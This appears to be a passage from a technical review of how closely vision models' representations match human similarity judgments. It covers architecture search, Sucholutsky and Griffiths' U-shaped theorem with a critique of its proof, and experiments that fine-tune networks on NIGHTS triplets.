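Kornblith and colleagues trained sixteen convolutional architectures in the same way, and the resulting models' zero-shot odd-one-out accuracies were within about two percentage points of each other. This range gives a rough idea of what an architecture search might achieve, and it includes NASNet-L, which was found by a search for high accuracy. A search for human alignment might find a better architecture, but these results show no sign of large differences for it to exploit.

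Fitting a linear map to human choices improves alignment far more. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' results, it raises ResNet-50 by 5.0 points and NASNet-L by 4.1. NASNet-L has the higher zero-shot score, but ResNet-50 is slightly ahead after fitting. A developer who plans to fit a map could therefore end up with a less aligned model by choosing an architecture by its zero-shot score.

Small differences are also hard to distinguish from chance when a search compares many candidates. The probing test uses about 54,000 triplets, so an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about 0.2 points if the answers are independent. Among 1,000 equally good candidates with independent errors, the highest score would be about 3.2 standard errors above the true value, an apparent gain of 0.7 points. The real figure could be lower because all candidates answer the same triplets, or higher because of chance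 differences in training. Researchers would have to confirm the top candidate's result on new images and with new random starting weights.

A wider search that included both convolutional networks and vision transformers might find larger differences in alignment, since transformers trained only on ImageNet-1k score about ten points lower before fitting. But that gap would mostly reflect the transformers' need for more data. Changing the training objective of a ResNet-50 moved zero-shot accuracy by up to seven points, so a search over training recipes looks more promising than one over architectures.

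*Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) notes that naively fitting a map from a model's representation to human judgments makes the representation less useful for other tasks. It contrasts this with gLocal, a 2023 method that fits the broad arrangement of images to human judgments, preserves the relations between neighbouring images, and maintains or slightly improves performance on other tasks. Retraining the whole network can improve alignment more than fitting a map. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that student networks retrained with AligNet were about equally aligned with people, whatever their pre-training. A network's original alignment therefore matters much less if a developer intends to retrain it this way.

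### The argument for a U-shaped relationship

Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that a higher alignment score doesn't always bring a benefit. In their account, a moderately aligned network learns new things less efficiently than one with either very high or very low alignment.

In their argument, a teacher, Alice, can see a new object, and a student, Bob, can't. Bob has to work out where the object belongs among objects that both already know. Alice can help only by answering questions such as whether the new object is closer to the cat than to the chair, and each answer provides one bit of information.

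If Alice and Bob represent the known objects identically, Bob needs at least on the order of d log n answers, where n is the number of known objects and d the number of dimensions in which they vary. If their representations differ, some answers mislead Bob. Let ε be the probability that the correct answer in Alice's representation is wrong in Bob's. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat this as a noisy communication channel that flips each bit with probability ε. The capacity of such a channel, meaning the most information that one answer can reliably carry, is

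C = 1 − H(ε), with H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The minimum number of answers then grows in proportion to 1/C:

| Share of answers flipped (ε) | Capacity in bits | Minimum answers, relative to perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No finite number is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.9 |

The table is symmetrical because a student who is nearly always wrong can be as well informed as one who is nearly always right. If Bob knows that 90% of the answers are flipped, he can reverse them all and be wrong only 10% of the time. If 50% are flipped, he can't learn anything from them.

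Under the resulting theorem, whichever of two students has an ε further from 0.5 needs fewer answers to learn a new object. Class labels can be converted into such answers, so Sucholutsky and Griffiths apply the theorem to few-shot learning, in which a network learns a new class from a few labelled images.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof compares only lower limits on the number of answers each student needs, which isn't enough to show who needs fewer. Suppose perfect agreement requires at least 100 answers. A student with an ε of 0.1 then needs at least 190, and one with an ε of 0.3 at least 840. If the better-aligned student needs 1,000 and the other 900, both lower limits hold but the theorem's conclusion is false. A complete proof would also need an upper limit on what the better-aligned student requires.

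Information theory provides such limits for ordinary noisy channels, where a sender can encode a long message so that the receiver can correct the errors, provided they are random. Bob's errors come from a fixed difference between two representations. If he places lizards near fruit because of their texture, he will make the same error when asked about the same lizard again, and he will probably make errors on similar animals too. The proof also doesn't show that an ordinary training algorithm can discover that most answers are flipped and reverse them.

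The theorem predicts the worst learning at an ε of 0.5, where a student agrees with the teacher on exactly half the questions. Real networks probably agree with people more often than that. In Marjieh and colleagues' ranking, the twentieth-placed family had an average correlation of 0.56 with human ratings, and a network with a clearly positive correlation should agree with people on more than half of the closer-than questions. If most of the 491 networks are above 50%, the least aligned ones are closest to 0.5 and should learn worst. The theorem would then predict that learning improves steadily with alignment across these networks, rather than a U-shaped pattern.

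### The most and least aligned models

The survey results nevertheless look U-shaped. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared the five most aligned models, the five closest to the average and the five least aligned. They tested them on ImageNet-A (photographs that fool most ImageNet classifiers), ImageNet-R (paintings, toys, statues and other renditions of ImageNet objects) and ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings):

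| Test images | Alignment measure | Most aligned | Average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Pearson | 59.93% | 10.26% | 30.89% |
| ImageNet-A | Triplet | 44.56% | 18.35% | 29.99% |
| ImageNet-R | Pearson | 61.57% | 39.16% | 51.33% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Pearson | 48.06% | 26.90% | 38.11% |

Few-shot learning on CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern. The most aligned models did best, and the least aligned did better than the average ones.

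These averages aren't corrected for ImageNet accuracy, which correlates at 0.81 to 0.86 with accuracy on the three harder sets. Each group also has only five models. The four BEiT models, which were good at few-shot learning despite very low alignment, may make up most of the least aligned group. If so, the left side of the U could reflect BEiT's pre-training more than any advantage of low alignment.

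For the full set of models, Sucholutsky and Griffiths did correct for ImageNet accuracy. They first converted each model's alignment a into

z² = ((a − μ)/σ)²

where μ is the average alignment and σ the standard deviation. A model with average alignment gets a value of zero, and the value rises in both directions. If the relationship is U-shaped, models with a higher z² should do better. After the correction, the correlations between z² and accuracy on the three harder image sets ranged from 0.11 to 0.24. They were statistically significant, but they account for only about 1% to 6% of the variation, so the 50-point gap on ImageNet-A greatly overstates how much alignment alone can predict. The relationship with learning from one example per class was stronger, at about 20% of the variation.

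Even the corrected results are weak evidence for a U-shaped relationship. The formula measures distance from the average model, while the theorem is about distance from 50% agreement. A positive correlation can also arise if a few highly aligned models do very well and the rest show no pattern. Fitting separate slopes to the models below and above the lowest point of the U would test both sides.

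The correction assumes a straight-line relationship with ImageNet accuracy. However, alignment follows a weak U-shape as accuracy increases, and scores on ImageNet-A may rise steeply only among the strongest classifiers. A straight line would then leave some of the effect of accuracy uncorrected. The correction also does not account for differences in pre-training data and model size, and the significance tests treat closely related models as independent.

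The theory predicts that robustness to adversarial examples, which it defines as the objects on which student and teacher disagree most, should instead rise steadily with alignment. But on ImageNet-A, which Sucholutsky and Griffiths use to test adversarial robustness, the group averages form a U. They explain that classification accuracy is only a rough measure of disagreement, so the results may reflect the U found in ordinary classification. This is possible, but then either pattern would have been compatible with the theory.

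The link between alignment and few-shot learning also depended on the kind of image. It was strongest for CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the ones people rated, weaker for pictures of clothing, and weakest for handwritten digits. Sucholutsky and Griffiths see no reason to expect human-like representations to help with problems such as protein folding or drug design, and recommend matching the laws that govern the problem instead.

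### Raising alignment directly

In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of making a network more aligned, which a correlation among finished models can't show. They trained networks on human judgments and compared each with its original version.

The judgments came from NIGHTS, a collection of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images. People saw a reference image and two variations, and chose the variation more like the reference. The images in a triplet show roughly the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, shape, colour or number of objects. Every triplet in the collection had at least six ratings, all in agreement.

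Training lowers the loss

max(0, m − ȳ Δd)

where Δd is the reference's distance from one variation minus its distance from the other, and ȳ is 1 or −1 depending on which variation people chose. The loss reaches zero once the preferred variation is closer by at least the margin m, which the researchers set at 0.05. They adjusted the networks with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

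The main experiments covered five vision transformers, including CLIP, DINO and DINOv2, and a combination of three models. The effect depended strongly on the task:

| Task | Comparisons in which the aligned version did better |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 |
| Labelling each part of an image (DINO and DINOv2 only) | 16 of 20 |
| Estimating depth (DINO and DINOv2 only) | 27 of 36 |
| Classifying natural images | 7 of 42 |

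Aligned networks were also better at finding a shop's picture of a garment from a customer's photograph. The share of correct first results rose from 4.59% to 8.62% for CLIP and from 13.54% to 23.39% for the combined model. In another test, a model that handles both images and text was better at classifying images, including medical ones, when aligned networks picked the three labelled examples it was shown.

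Ordinary classification mostly got worse. DINO's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 72.6% on textures and from 96.7% to 93.2% on flowers. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that training on NIGHTS teaches a network to treat images with similar layouts and colours as alike, which lowers accuracy when similar-looking images belong to different classes. Five of the seven successes in classification came from one set of house-number photographs.

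The benefits don't seem specific to transformers. The researchers also trained small networks on top of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and both made smaller counting errors afterwards. In the clothing search, ConvNeXt's first result was correct 2.81% of the time, up from 2.12%, while ResNet-50's scores were too low to interpret.

The kind of human judgment mattered as much as the task. Sundaram and colleagues repeated the training with the same number of triplets from other sources. Judgments of distorted patches from BAPPS and triplets built from ImageNet classes made little difference to performance on counting and clothing search. Odd-one-out choices from THINGS made performance on both tasks worse overall. The researchers think that THINGS choices depend on broad concepts, such as the difference between an aeroplane and an elephant, that don't help with counting or telling two shirts apart.

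More training on human judgments wasn't always better either. Performance on the clothing search rose quickly early in training on NIGHTS, then declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above the original network's. An architecture search that maximised only agreement with people could also go past the most useful level of alignment. Researchers would need to choose judgments that suit the intended task and test each candidate on both that task and alignment.
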